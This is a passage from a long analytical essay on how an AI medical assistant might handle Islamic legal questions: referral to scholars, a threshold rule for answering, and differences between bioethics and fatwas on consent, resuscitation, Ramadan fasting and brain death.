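If the rule is "ask a scholar", the assistant still has to work out which scholar, and some of the decisions in the ventilator case aren't a scholar's to make.

The patient's own scholar has the best claim to answer the religious question. For a Shia family, this is normally the marja' or one of his representatives. The scholar may already know the family, but he may be hard to reach at night and know little about intensive care.

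A national fatwa body is easier to find and knows local law and custom. Meerangani and colleagues write that in Malaysia, the states' mufti departments issue binding rulings and a federal department coordinates them. An assistant there therefore has to know which state the patient is in. Turkey has a single state body, Diyanet, which follows the Hanafi school. But Koru writes that many Turks treat its opinion as one among many, and that in the 1950s the Süleymancı religious order held that Muslims should not pray with Diyanet's imams. An assistant that referred every Turkish patient to Diyanet would be sending some of them to an authority they reject.

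An international academy where jurists and physicians decide jointly is valuable for a question as technical as brain death. But it rules on general questions, and families can't call it about their own case. A hospital ethics committee can meet the same day, hear from the relatives and the doctors, and recommend what the hospital should do. It usually has no standing in Islamic law, although it can invite a Muslim scholar. The country's law determines what the doctors may do and who speaks for an unconscious patient.

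These parties answer different questions, so some apparent conflicts are manageable. Suppose the father's marja' holds that he is alive until his heart stops, while the country's law counts him as dead. The assistant can tell the daughter that her marja's ruling concerns what she may agree to, and that the law concerns what the hospital may do without her agreement. If the hospital stops the ventilator over her objection, she has not consented to something her marja' forbids. She could still ask the ethics committee for more time or a transfer to another hospital. The assistant would mislead her if it presented either the legal or the religious position as the whole answer.

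If the father's scholar and the national body disagree, the family can follow the scholar's ruling unless the state has adopted the national body's view as law. Jurists have a maxim for such cases that the ruler's decision settles a dispute. The Arabic word for "ruler", *hakim*, also means "judge", and jurists typically apply the maxim to court judgments. For example, if jurists disagree about whether a type of contract is valid and a judge upholds such a contract, the parties have to honour it, and another judge can't reopen the case merely because he prefers the other opinion.

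The maxim ends the dispute in practice without showing which jurist was right. In a Muslim country whose law recognises brain death, it would support a hospital that acts on the law, and the assistant could explain this to the family, but it wouldn't oblige the family's scholar to change his mind. Jurists also commonly keep acts of worship outside the maxim, so a statute on brain death might not settle when the family should hold the funeral prayer. The maxim assumes a ruler with authority in Islamic law, so it is a much weaker argument in Chicago or Paris. It also leaves open whether any state should choose an assistant's religious authorities.

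### A rule for when to refer

An assistant that referred every question with religious content to a scholar would be useless to a patient who only wants to know whether Islam excuses seriously ill people from fasting. The assistant needs a rule for when to refer, based on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −w and a referral r. If the assistant has a chance p of being right, answering is worth p − w(1 − p) on average. It should answer only if this is more than r, which means

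p > (r + w) / (1 + w)

Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (w = 4), and a referral is worth 0.2 (r = 0.2) because it usually leads to a good answer after some delay. The threshold is then 4.2/5, or 0.84. If no scholar can be reached and referral leaves the patient worse off (r = −1), the threshold falls to 3/5, or 0.60. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real patients.

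The value of a referral depends on the scholar at the other end. If he has a chance q of being right and the delay costs c, then r = q − w(1 − q) − c, and the rule becomes

p > q − c / (1 + w)

A scholar who is right 95% of the time and a delay penalty of 0.55 give the same threshold of 0.84. Under this form of the rule, the assistant answers when it is nearly as reliable as the scholar, with some allowance for the harm of waiting. As models improve, they would pass the threshold more often.

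Dar al-Ifta would object that a fatwa from an unqualified source is wrong even if its content is correct. The rule can respect this objection if it covers only reporting rulings. There is a right answer to what a particular marja' has ruled about brain death, and an assistant with the published ruling may well be more than 84% likely to give it. But if the daughter asks whether her father is dead in the sight of God, the assistant should refer her to a scholar whatever its score on other questions, because there is no agreed answer for measuring p.

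Even for reporting, the assistant needs a reliable estimate of p for each question. The best model in the Qatari researchers' comparison scored 67% on open-ended questions. If a model had that chance of being right on a question, it should refer the question when a scholar is available and answer when none is. But the 67% is an average over easy questions that the model nearly always gets right and hard ones that it nearly always gets wrong. An overconfident model will answer some of the hard ones, and researchers have to measure separately how well current models abstain when they should.

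### Emergencies, access and evasion

Referral works badly in an emergency. Suppose a woman has a large clot in her lung and her husband asks at two in the morning whether she may have heparin, a blood thinner usually made from pig intestines. An hour's delay could kill her. With r at −3 and w still at 4, the threshold falls to 0.20, and the assistant can be much more confident than that in the rule of necessity. It should say that the doctors need to treat her now, and that Islamic law permits a forbidden substance when it is needed to save a life. He can ask a scholar about the details afterwards. The ventilator case is much less urgent, because the machine can usually keep running while the family calls a scholar.

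Lack of access to scholars is a larger problem because it is permanent. A family in Cairo can visit Dar al-Ifta, but a refugee family in a small European town may know no mufti who speaks their language, and a woman may not want to ask the men at her mosque about bleeding after a miscarriage. Dar al-Ifta also answers questions through an app, mostly in English and French, but its muftis issued only 3,470 fatwas that way in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*. That is fewer than ten a day, a tiny fraction of the questions people ask the Qatari system.

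The referral rule makes this inequality worse in one respect. Families with a scholar nearby would get an answer from the assistant only when it was at least 84% likely to be right, while families without one would get answers that were only 60% likely to be right. Each family might still be better off than with no answer, but those without a scholar would receive more wrong answers. A hospital can reduce the gap by paying for a scholar on call by telephone or video, which makes a referral more useful for everybody.

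Developers and hospitals may also like referral for the wrong reasons. The advice "Please consult your imam" is easy to give, can't be wrong and ends a difficult conversation. The Jordanian department's mufti considers a case before declining to answer. An assistant that refers every question containing the word "halal" skips that step, and it may leave a patient without the medical information she needs to ask the scholar a useful question.

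A useful referral takes more work. Ayyad accepts that AI can help people formulate their questions before they approach a scholar. For the daughter, the assistant could draft a message explaining that her father had a bleed in the brain on Monday, that two doctors have found no brain function and no attempt to breathe, and that his heart beats while the ventilator supplies air. The message would also say that he is legally dead, that the doctors want to stop the ventilator on Thursday, and that he followed a particular scholar, whom it would name. She could then ask whether the family may agree, and what they should do if the hospital goes ahead without their agreement.

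A doctor should check the message before it goes out. If the assistant described brain death as a deep coma, the mufti would be ruling on a different condition. Al-Sharif puts the religious responsibility for a fatwa entirely on the mufti and forbids him to relay a ruling he doesn't understand. But a mufti can't easily tell when a medical summary is wrong, and whoever supplied it surely shares the blame.

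Referring families to scholars also doesn't remove the developer's values from the assistant, because someone has to decide which scholars to list and in what order. If one council accepts brain death as death and another doesn't, a hospital that lists only the first can largely predict what most families will be told. This is especially worrying when the hospital needs the bed or hopes for organs. The assistant should ask the family whom they follow before it suggests anyone. If they follow no one, it can offer several contacts, say who compiled the list and mention any position the contacts have published on the question.

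### Chatbots run by religious bodies

Some bodies that warn against AI now run or plan their own AI services. In early November 2026, Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Muslim organisations, launched ChatHPT in Surabaya. Anwar (2026), in *Muhammadiyah Luncurkan Chat HPT, Generasi Muda Bisa Akses Putusan Tarjih Lewat Platform*, reports that it should make the organisation's religious views and decisions easier for young people to find. Sumiyati (2026), in *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT, Chatbot AI yang Bisa Jawab Pertanyaan*, reports that the chatbot answers by referring to Muhammadiyah's official documents. However, Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) notes that users may not treat its answers as official fatwas.

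Dar al-Ifta has built a much larger platform, Hasin. Shorouk News' *الإفتاء* (2026) reports that it contains 10 million fatwas and 30 million legal and linguistic entries. Vetogate's November 26 column, *حصين.. هدية فضيلة المفتي للعالم الإسلامي* (2026), says that Dar al-Ifta was still preparing the launch and that the application will answer the public's questions about fatwas. According to Ali's *مفتى الجمهورية* (2026), Ayyad insisted on November 25 that Hasin is no substitute for scholars. Fourteen months earlier, he had ruled against relying on AI. His two positions are consistent if people use Hasin to look up rulings and take their own cases to a mufti. It is doubtful that they will, because a person who types in her situation and receives an answer from Egypt's fatwa authority may reasonably think she has received a fatwa.

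Turkey's official service is Diyanet, a large state-funded organisation that answers religious questions and has its own website. Koru describes Turks searching online for rulings on matters such as organ transplants and comparing what they find. These searches have declined in the 2020s, and he guesses that people now ask chatbots instead. Haberler's *Diyanet Başkanı Arpaguş, fetva karmaşasına karşı dijital platform çağrısı yaptı* (2026) reports that Diyanet's head, Safi Arpaguş, called on November 23, 2026 for a trustworthy digital platform to counter the confusion of conflicting fatwas. He spoke a day before the Istanbul declaration, at the same meeting.

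A religious body's own chatbot avoids the problem of unreviewed sources that Abdel Karim raises, because the body chooses the documents. But it doesn't provide a mufti who knows the questioner or takes responsibility for the answer. An official name could even make users more likely to mistake a machine's synthesis for a scholar's reasoning, which Meerangani and colleagues call an "epistemic delusion". Such a service could still be useful to a medical assistant. For a patient who follows Muhammadiyah, the assistant could retrieve the organisation's published position and label it as general and not applied by anyone to her case.

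Saudi Arabia's Manara robot answers visitors' religious questions at the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Middle East AI News reports that it works from a database and can connect people to senior clerics by video call when a complex question isn't stored there. A hospital could do the same with a tablet at the bedside, with a doctor in the room to answer the cleric's questions about the father's brain.

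## Where the four principles and Islamic law lead to different clinical decisions

In much of ordinary care, the four principles and Islamic law nearly always lead to the same decision, so a hospital could build its assistant on either without having to find the right scholar. The choice of framework matters more for consent, life support and fasting, though even there the two sometimes agree on what to do and differ only over the reasons or over who decides.

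### Consent and the family

Suppose a woman in labour refuses an emergency caesarean because she wants to leave the outcome to God. She understands that she and the baby may die. Most bioethicists who work from the four principles would want her doctors to explain the danger again, try to persuade her, and accept her refusal if she stood by it.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Consent for Emergency Surgeries* (2009) reaches the opposite conclusion. If either parent refuses a caesarean that is necessary to save the mother or the baby, doctors should ignore the refusal, and the right to consent passes to a state body. For other urgent treatment, such as removing an inflamed appendix, a competent adult has a duty to agree and sins by refusing, and the doctor may treat the patient anyway on grounds of necessity. The doctors must first explain the danger, make every effort to change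 the patient's mind and document the refusal. At least three consultants other than the treating doctor must confirm the diagnosis and proposed treatment. In *Consent for Urgent Surgeries* (2007), the academy had allowed doctors to treat unconscious patients without consent, as the four principles also do, but postponed a decision on patients who refuse.

The four principles and the academy's rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the appendix case, the academy permits the doctor to operate but doesn't oblige him to, so a Muslim surgeon in Britain could respect the refusal without breaking the ruling. But if the woman in labour asked whether she might refuse, an assistant that followed the four principles would tell her she has a right to, while one that followed the academy would tell her that refusing is a sin.

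Jurists disagree about whether medical treatment is obligatory. *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support* (Mohiuddin, Suleman and colleagues, 2020) cites al-Qaradawi and the British mufti Muhammad ibn Adam al-Kawthari, who both report that most jurists consider treatment merely permissible, so a person who declines it does nothing wrong. The academy's *Medical Treatments* (1992) makes treatment obligatory if going without it may lead to death, disability or the loss of an organ. *Death Be Not Proud*, a commentary on intensive care, describes an intermediate rule, under which nobody near the end of life has to seek treatment unless it is likely to help. That rule might excuse a man who declines a fourth round of chemotherapy, but not a woman who declines a caesarean that would probably save her.

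The frameworks agree about who decides on non-urgent treatment. The 1992 resolution requires the patient's consent if the patient has full legal capacity, and a guardian's consent if not. The guardian must act in the patient's interest. If the guardian's refusal would clearly harm the patient, the right to consent passes to the next guardian and eventually to the authorities.

A competent woman's father therefore has no veto under this ruling, but in some places he has one in practice. In interviews for *Doctors' experiences on dealing with informed consent required for lifesaving interventions*, doctors in Somalia said they could obtain consent for a life-saving caesarean only from the woman's father or, if he was unavailable, her brother, uncle or clan leader. Her mother's relatives could not give it. The doctors attributed this to cultural practice. Neither framework supports this practice,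 since the woman's own consent comes first under both, and the academy lets doctors operate without anyone's consent if there is no time to wait.

Studies of Muslim patients often blur this distinction. *Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions in end-of-life care for Muslim patients* lists family decision-making as the Islamic alternative to autonomy, in a table adapted from Chamsi-Pasha and Albar. But Chamsi-Pasha and Albar leave the decision to the competent adult and only observe that relatives often share in it. A patient who wants her family's advice can have it under either framework. A developer who relied on the table might believe that Islamic law requires the family's permission and make the assistant seek it.

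Public opinion can also differ from the rulings about children. In *Attitudes toward the Care of Children with Cancer in Saudi*, a survey whose respondents included parents, doctors and nurses, more than half agreed that parents have a right to refuse treatment for their child, and 24.3% agreed that the child does. The academy says doctors should disregard a parent's refusal if the treatment is urgent. An assistant that matched the survey could therefore give parents more power than the academy allows.

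### Resuscitation and life support

Saudi policy on resuscitation rests on fatwa No. 12086 of the country's Permanent Committee for Islamic Research and Fatwas. The Saudi Health Council's *National Policy and Procedure for Do-Not-Resuscitate (DNR) Status* (2017) dates the fatwa to 30/6/1409 in the Islamic calendar, which was in early February 1989, although some medical articles give the year as 1988. IslamQA's *Ruling on removing life-support for a cancer patient* (2010) quotes the committee's ruling in English without its number, but the conditions match those that Mohiuddin and colleagues list for the committee's 1989 fatwa. Doctors need not resuscitate a patient who:

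- is dead on arrival at the hospital;
- is in a condition that makes resuscitation inappropriate;
- has an untreatable illness and is certain to die of it;
- is incapacitated or vegetative and also has advanced cancer, another long-term illness, or heart and lung disease that has caused repeated arrests;
- has untreatable brain damage;
- would gain nothing from resuscitation.

In every case except the first, three trustworthy specialists have to agree. The last item adds that doctors should disregard the relatives' opinion about life support, because it is not the relatives' specialty. The ruling does not mention the patient's wishes.

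A doctor applying the four principles would agree that nobody has to attempt a useless resuscitation, so the two frameworks usually lead to the same decision for a patient who is certain to die. They differ more over who decides, especially in the fourth case. Resuscitation might well restart the heart of a man in a vegetative state who has chronic lung disease. Whether to attempt it depends partly on what sort of life he would have wanted to prolong, so respect for autonomy would require the doctors to ask his family what he used to say about it. The Saudi ruling leaves the decision to three specialists. If he had wanted every chance of survival, the four principles might protect his life more than the Islamic ruling does.

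The 2017 policy gives patients and families a somewhat larger role. Three doctors, including the consultant in charge, must still sign the order, and their recommendation should refer to discussions with the patient or a relative. However, the doctors inform the patient or family only "when appropriate or necessary", and the consultant judges when that is. The policy has a procedure for disagreements among doctors but none for a family that objects. Someone working from the four principles would normally insist on telling a competent patient about such an order. Alfahmi, who argues from Islamic law that doctors must tell dying patients the truth, would probably insist on it too.

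Jordan's official fatwa body, the Iftaa' Department, gives the patient more say. Its *Ruling on Refraining from CPR in case of Cardiac Arrest* (2019) allows a conscious patient to sign a form refusing resuscitation, and lets doctors withhold it if at least three specialists report that treatment is hopeless. As evidence it cites the death of the caliph Umar, who was stabbed in the abdomen. When the date drink and then the milk people gave him ran out of the wound, they realised he was dying and stopped treating him. A note to the ruling adds that a patient may decline treatment if he is content with what God has decreed, but that a doctor may not withhold it on the pretext that it is useless. This prohibition is hard to reconcile with the permission for doctors to withhold resuscitation, unless it applies only to patients who still want treatment.

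Patients may rarely use the form. *Advance directive preferences of patients with chronic and terminal illness*, a Saudi study, describes advance directives as deeply rooted in Islamic teaching but rare among Arab patients. If a patient's family has hidden from her that she is dying, as with the woman in Alfahmi's hospital, she has no reason to ask for the form.

The four principles and Islamic law can lead to different decisions when a competent patient who could recover refuses resuscitation. The four principles would normally support her refusal. Saudi policy recommends do-not-resuscitate orders for terminally ill patients whom resuscitation would not save, so she would not qualify. The Jordanian position is less clear, because the department tells patients to accept resuscitation to preserve life but also recognises a right to abstain from treatment.

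Most published rulings allow doctors to stop life support at some point. Mohiuddin and colleagues found 16 Sunni fatwas on withholding or withdrawing life support, half from councils and half from individual scholars, and 15 allowed it under certain conditions. In the exception, the Saudi judge Hani al-Jubayr addressed a different question, whether a terminally ill patient in great pain may ask doctors to end his life. The search dates from 2014 and covered articles in English, so it does not show what all jurists think, but it is strong evidence that Islamic law does not always require maximum treatment.

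The conditions vary, and some conflict with secular practice. Several fatwas distinguish a ventilator, which doctors may stop, from food, fluids and pain relief, which they should continue. British guidance permits doctors to withdraw tube feeding as well as ventilation. In 2010 the Islamic Fiqh Academy of India allowed relatives to ask for the removal of a ventilator once doctors had lost hope. It also allowed families to forgo a ventilator they could not afford, even when there was still hope. Someone working from the four principles would probably consider it unjust to forgo treatment for lack of money and try to find the funds. The questioner in IslamQA's ruling also mentioned that life support was costing the patient's family about 25,000 riyals a day, but IslamQA based its answer only on the three specialists' opinion.

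A family's religious objection may also go beyond what jurists require. *Death Be Not Proud* discusses a Mr Khan, whose family insisted on treatment that his doctors thought would probably harm him, until the doctors went to court. The commentary concludes that the family should not have insisted on religious grounds, since Islamic law did not require the treatment. But most of these fatwas permit doctors to stop treatment without obliging anyone to agree. A family that asks for another week may therefore understand Islamic law correctly, though it can't claim that the law forbids stopping.

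The Saudi ruling might even help the daughter whose father is on a ventilator. It covers untreatable brain damage, so a jurist who followed it could let the doctors stop ventilation without first deciding whether brain death counts as death. There is some doubt about this use because Mohiuddin and colleagues classify the ruling as one on withholding resuscitation, while IslamQA applies it to withdrawing life support already in use.

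### Fasting against medical advice

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes tells her doctor that she will fast throughout Ramadan, although her blood sugar fell dangerously low a month ago. A doctor working from the four principles would explain the risk and advise her not to fast. If she insisted, he would adjust her insulin, tell her when to break the fast, and accept that the decision was hers.

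The Qur'an excuses people who are ill and tells them to fast on other days instead. The International Diabetes Federation's *Ramadan and Diabetes* (2024), a guide for patients, quotes the verse, which adds that God intends ease for believers and not hardship. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Diabetes and Fasting* (2009) forbids the woman to fast, although the exemption could be read as leaving the choice to her. The academy sorts people with diabetes into four categories by their risk of complications. The two highest-risk categories include everyone with type 1 diabetes, people on dialysis, anyone who has had severe low blood sugar in the three months before Ramadan, and people who live alone and inject insulin. People in these categories must not fast, because specialists are certain or think it most likely that fasting would cause them grave harm, and the Qur'an forbids believers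 to destroy themselves. Anyone among them who fasts anyway commits a sin, although the fast is valid.

People in the two lower categories have stable, well-controlled diabetes, and the academy does not allow them to break the fast. A man who controls his diabetes by diet alone might decide not to fast because he feels better when he eats regularly. The four principles give a doctor no reason to object, but according to the academy the man would be neglecting a duty.

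For the woman at high risk, the doctor would do almost the same thing under either framework. The academy asks doctors to explain the danger and doesn't authorise them to stop her. But she is probably fasting because she believes God wants her to, and if she accepts the academy's authority, she is mistaken about that. A doctor who only warns her about low blood sugar and then respects her choice leaves the mistake uncorrected. She may even see the danger as a sacrifice that makes her fast more worthy.

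A defender of the four principles can reply that an autonomous choice requires understanding, so the doctor should tell her about the ruling. That seems right, but the doctor, or the assistant, then depends on Islamic law for the information that matters most to her decision. They also have to be careful about whose ruling they mention. The Saudi Ministry of Health (2013) reported a lecture in which Sa'ad al-Khathlan, a member of the country's Council of Senior Scholars, said that people with type 1 diabetes are allowed to break the fast. If he meant only that they may break it, she isn't sinning by fasting, although he may not have been discussing patients at her level of risk.

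Because the ruling depends on the medical category, a doctor's estimate of risk has religious consequences. An assistant that told everyone with diabetes not to fast, as a precaution, would be telling some of them to neglect an obligation. Health leaflets can contain a subtler error. *Ramadan and Diabetes*, the Australian Diabetes Society's guidance sheet for imams, states that people at high or very high risk "must not fast", while those at moderate or low risk "could fast". The academy would say that the second group has to fast. It also asks scholars to send people who want a fatwa on fasting to doctors who understand both the medicine and the religious rules.

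Many patients never have that conversation. *Clinical Considerations While Providing Care for Patients During Ramadan* (Khan, Siraj and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with Muslims who had chronic diseases, many of whom continued to fast despite the risks because they found it spiritually fulfilling, feared guilt or felt pressure from others. Pregnant Muslims in the United States avoided asking clinicians about fasting because they expected disrespect or "a blanket prohibition" without a proper explanation. Their expectation may be reasonable, since most doctors in a New York study who treated patients with diabetes during Ramadan did not ask whether they were fasting or adjust their medicines.

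Khan and colleagues also cite a study of Massachusetts health records that found more hospital admissions and emergency visits among Muslims than non-Muslims during Ramadan, largely because chronic diseases had worsened. That comparison alone can't show that fasting was the cause, since the groups might differ in other months too. Adapting treatment to the fast can help. When one tuberculosis programme delivered medicines to patients' homes in the evening, fasting Muslims completed their treatment about as often as non-Muslims. Clinicians could adopt such a measure without settling any ethical question.

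### How often the frameworks conflict

The fullest evidence from British practice comes from 76 interviews conducted between 2018 and 2020 with Muslim patients, relatives and people who provide end-of-life care. Suleman analysed all of them in *The balancing of virtues* and found that Islam was central to the way many of the Muslim interviewees thought about death and dying. *The Moral Universe of Muslim Healthcare Practitioners in the UK*, published in February 2026, used the same interviews to study conflicts between Islamic and secular ethics. Its abstract also cites 76 interviews, but the analysis covers only 17 Muslim clinicians: 13 doctors, two nurses and two allied health professionals.

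These clinicians were uncomfortable with decisions that might shorten a patient's life. Some found it distressing to sign do-not-resuscitate orders, and one felt "absolutely dreadful" when asked to stop a patient's food and fluids. Some asked religious scholars for guidance or relied on colleagues who shared their values. One left decisions to the patient as often as possible to keep personal views out of the work, so respect for autonomy was partly a way of coping with the conflict.

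Their distress is stronger evidence about working in the National Health Service than about Islamic law. The clinician's reaction to stopping food and fluids fits the fatwas that forbid it, but nearly all the rulings that Mohiuddin and colleagues reviewed would allow a do-not-resuscitate order for a dying patient. Clinicians who find such orders distressing may follow a stricter scholar, or may find it hard to do something they know is allowed. The interviews were not designed to study moral distress at work, and the analysis does not include a count of end-of-life decisions that caused no difficulty.

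*Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions* can't supply that count either. Its reviewers selected 12 studies from 9,237 search results, including only those that described a tension between biomedical and Islamic ethics. Ten of the 12 came from Europe or the United States. The review is useful for identifying what people disagree about, but its criteria would have excluded a study of a hospital where such disagreements never arose.

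Surveys in Muslim-majority countries report percentages, but they measure opinions rather than clinical decisions. One of the 12 studies questioned 152 final-year medical students in Khartoum, and 76.6% opposed euthanasia. Opposition was 95.4% among the strongly religious students and 46.3% among the moderately religious ones. Fatwas generally forbid euthanasia, so the lower figure shows how far Muslim medical students' opinions can differ from the rulings. *Awareness of do-not-resuscitate orders in the outpatient setting in Saudi Arabia* (2017) found opinion divided on the religious and ethical aspects of these orders, 28 years after the Permanent Committee had ruled on them. Some of the apparent conflict between Islam and medicine may therefore come from people not knowing the rulings, and an assistant could help by reporting them accurately.

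To measure how often the frameworks themselves conflict, researchers would have to ask clinical ethicists and muftis to judge independently every decision made on a ward over several months. They would need to record both what each group would do and who it thought should decide, because the Saudi fatwa and the four principles often agree about the treatment but disagree about the family's role. The result would also depend on which muftis took part. A panel that followed the academy would overrule the woman who refuses a caesarean, while one that considered treatment merely permissible might side with her and the bioethicists.

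## Where Muslim jurists disagree on medical questions

Muslim jurists disagree on many medical questions, which makes it much harder for a developer to build an assistant that follows Islamic law. The Islamic tradition accepts much of this disagreement as legitimate. Four disputes show how it arises: whether brain death is death, whether a vaccine made with a pig enzyme is forbidden, whether babies may drink milk from a milk bank, and whether infertile couples may use donated eggs or sperm.

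Jurists who reach opposite rulings may disagree about the medical facts. They may agree on the facts but draw different analogies with settled cases. They may apply different maxims, or apply the same maxim more or less strictly. They may also disagree about who has the authority to decide, since doctors as well as jurists can have it. The source of a dispute matters to a developer because new evidence can settle a disagreement about facts but usually has little effect on the other kinds.

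### Brain death

In December 1985, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy discussed life support in Jeddah but put off a decision because several aspects still needed clarifying. It asked for a summary of the studies by the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences in Kuwait (*Life-Support Equipment*, 1985). Ten months later in Amman, the academy ruled that a person is dead, with all the legal consequences of death, if he shows either of two signs (*Life-Support Equipment*, 1986). One is a complete arrest of the heart and breathing that doctors confirm is irreversible. The other is the end of all brain activity, if doctors confirm that this is irreversible and that the brain has begun to decompose. The English web page breaks off just before the word for decomposition, but the Arabic text includes it.

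The Muslim World League's academy considered the Amman resolution at its meeting in Mecca from October 17 to 21, 1987, and reached a different conclusion. Under its ruling, which IslamOnline reproduces in Arabic, doctors may remove a ventilator once all the patient's brain functions have stopped permanently and three specialists agree that the loss is irreversible. But the patient is not legally dead until his heart and breathing have stopped completely after the machines are removed.

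Either ruling could therefore allow the daughter's family to let the doctors stop her father's ventilator, but the academies disagree about when he dies. If he meets the 1986 definition, he is already dead, while under the 1987 ruling he dies after the doctors switch off the machine. The difference affects when his widow's waiting period before remarriage begins and who inherits if a relative dies between the two possible times of death. It matters most for organ donation, because surgeons want to remove organs while the heart is still supplying them with blood.

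Padela and Rashid (2022), in *Islamic Perspectives on Death by Neurologic Criteria*, sort jurists into three camps. The first holds that a person is alive until the heart and breathing stop. The second accepts brain death as death. The third, which includes the 1987 ruling, places the brain-dead patient in a state of "unstable life", a category that classical jurists used to decide who was guilty of a killing when the victim already had a serious injury. By Padela and Rashid's account, all three camps allow doctors to withdraw life support after brain death but delay burial until the heart stops. They disagree about when organs may be removed for donation. The first camp requires the heart to have stopped, the second accepts brain death, and members of the third disagree with one another.

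Padela and Rashid call the agreement on withdrawal a near-consensus among Sunni jurists, but there are important exceptions. *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 100*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, names four scholars who reject brain death, including a former grand mufti of Saudi Arabia and a former head of al-Azhar in Cairo, and presents their position as a ban on switching off the machine. According to *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, many scholars of the Deobandi and Barelvi movements in South Asia also hold that a patient with a beating heart is alive, as does the Shia Grand Ayatollah Sistani. On that view, withdrawing ventilation is killing. If the father followed one of these scholars, his daughter might well get a different answer than either academy would give.

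### Why the jurists part over brain death

All the jurists agree that death is the departure of the soul from the body. They disagree mainly over whether that departure has physical signs. Those who accept brain death can draw on Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century jurist in Damascus, who wrote that a fetus at first only grows and takes nourishment, like a plant, and gains sensation and voluntary movement when the soul joins it. They can argue that if a body can grow without a soul, a warm body on a ventilator may also lack one.

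The jurist Muhammad Na'im Yasin concluded that brain death can mark the moment when the soul leaves. Ali's *Can Neuroscience Aid in Establishing an Islamic View of Death* describes how Yasin reached this conclusion by comparing what medieval scholars said about the functions of the soul with what neuroscientists say about the functions of the brain. An opponent can accept the neuroscience and still reject this analogy, because the soul is immaterial and the Qur'an says that people have been given little knowledge of it.

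The jurists also disagree over the maxim on certainty, which those who reject brain death use to keep treating the father as alive. They cite the Qur'anic story of the Companions of the Cave, whom God put to sleep for many years and then woke, as evidence that a person can lose his senses without dying. Supporters of brain death can answer that jurists settle many legal questions on "dominant probability", meaning that the alternative is unlikely enough to dismiss. Padela and Rashid point out that the councils require certainty about brain death without explaining which standard of certainty they mean. If the councils mean that error must be impossible, hardly any medical test could meet their standard.

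Some of the dispute is about medical facts. The 1986 resolution, which the European Council for Fatwa and Research ratified in 2000, requires all brain activity to have ended. But many patients whom doctors declare brain dead still have electrical activity in the brain or a working hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hormones and temperature. The usual tests don't check whether the brain is decomposing. Hussain (2022) concludes that the academy's definition doesn't match brain death as doctors diagnose it anywhere in the world.

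An assistant therefore shouldn't tell the daughter that the academy considers her father dead merely because two doctors have found no brain function. It could say that the academy accepts brain death in principle but requires decomposition of the brain, which hospitals don't normally test for. The assistant would have to read the resolution itself to know this, since the Malaysian office's summary leaves out that condition.

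Jurists also disagree about who should decide whether someone has died. Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, a former grand mufti of Egypt, considered it a medical question. Ali Gomaa, who later held the same office, replied that doctors can't claim the decision for themselves, because it concerns the truth about a human being and not just a definition. Grundmann (2004), in *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation*, found in the records of the 1986 debate that some jurists similarly distrusted doctors, suspecting that they wanted organs and might be deliberately imprecise about the diagnosis. The academy passed the resolution by a majority, and members raised the same doubts again in 1988.

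Muslim jurists depend on doctors, some of whom act almost as co-muftis. Padela (2021) writes in *Jurists, Physicians, and Other Experts in Dialogue* that, in his experience, doctors may even write the fatwas that jurists sign. A developer who tries to separate a council's medical premises from its religious reasoning may therefore find that the same people supplied both.

Several countries have had more than one position on brain death. According to Grundmann, Kuwait's ministry of religious endowments agreed in 1981 that doctors could turn off a respirator after brain death, but changed its mind three years later because it doubted the diagnosis was reliable. Padela and Rashid report that one South African Muslim council accepted brain death in 1994 and another rejected it in 1995. Iran's parliament passed a law in 2000 on transplants from brain-dead patients, and the judiciary's legal department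 stated in 2008 that brain death has all the legal consequences of death. Some of Iran's grand ayatollahs disagree. Jordan's position has been steadier. Its Iftaa' Board accepted brain death in 1988, following the Amman resolution, and has since reaffirmed its decision.

Even specialists have trouble keeping track of the positions. Padela and Rashid first list Ayatollah Makarem Shirazi among those who accept brain death, then among those who accept it for transplants but not for burial. They place the Kuwaiti medical organisation in the "unstable life" camp, and Hussain likewise writes that the organisation rejected brain death as death. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* counts it as broadly accepting brain death. A language model that learned the rulings from such articles would probably give contradictory answers too.

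### What AI monitoring could add

*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* also considers what would happen if machines measured consciousness more finely than doctors can. Brain scans and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, have found signs of awareness in up to a quarter of patients who seemed unresponsive at the bedside. These patients were in what doctors used to call a vegetative state, so they were not brain dead. But the paper reports, without citing an example, that researchers are increasingly evaluating similar AI systems as confirmatory tests for brain death. It describes a hypothetical system that gives a patient an 87% probability of having irreversibly lost integrated brain function and a 13% probability of retaining some activity.

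The paper argues that such a score is only a probability, not certainty or legal proof. The training data come mostly from Europe and North America, and no measurement of the brain can show whether the soul is present. But a score that other evaluators can reproduce is more than a vague doubt, and Islamic law resolves doubts about a life in favour of protecting it. A doctor can use discretion about a slight unease, but someone has to justify ignoring a recorded 13%. A more informative test could therefore make it harder to permit withdrawal.

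This seems right for a score of 13%, but a reliable system might report a probability of one in ten thousand for most brain-dead patients. That would strengthen the case of jurists who accept dominant probability. It wouldn't satisfy those who think the soul's departure can't be measured, so better monitoring might narrow the dispute without ending it. The paper also notes that monitoring could show activity fading and returning over several hours, whereas inheritance law requires a single moment of death.

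### A pig enzyme in a vaccine

On March 16, 2021, Indonesia's national council of religious scholars (MUI) ruled that AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine was forbidden but that Muslims could use it out of necessity (MUI, *Lima Hal Ini Membuat Vaksin Produksi AstraZeneca Mubah Digunakan*, 2021). The manufacturer had used trypsin, an enzyme from pig pancreas, to detach the cells used to grow the vaccine virus from the material they grow on. Five days later, the council's East Java branch declared the vaccine halal and pure. According to PWMU.CO's *Halal Haram Vaksin AstraZeneca*, the branch reasoned that the pig material had undergone *istihalah*, a transformation into a different substance.

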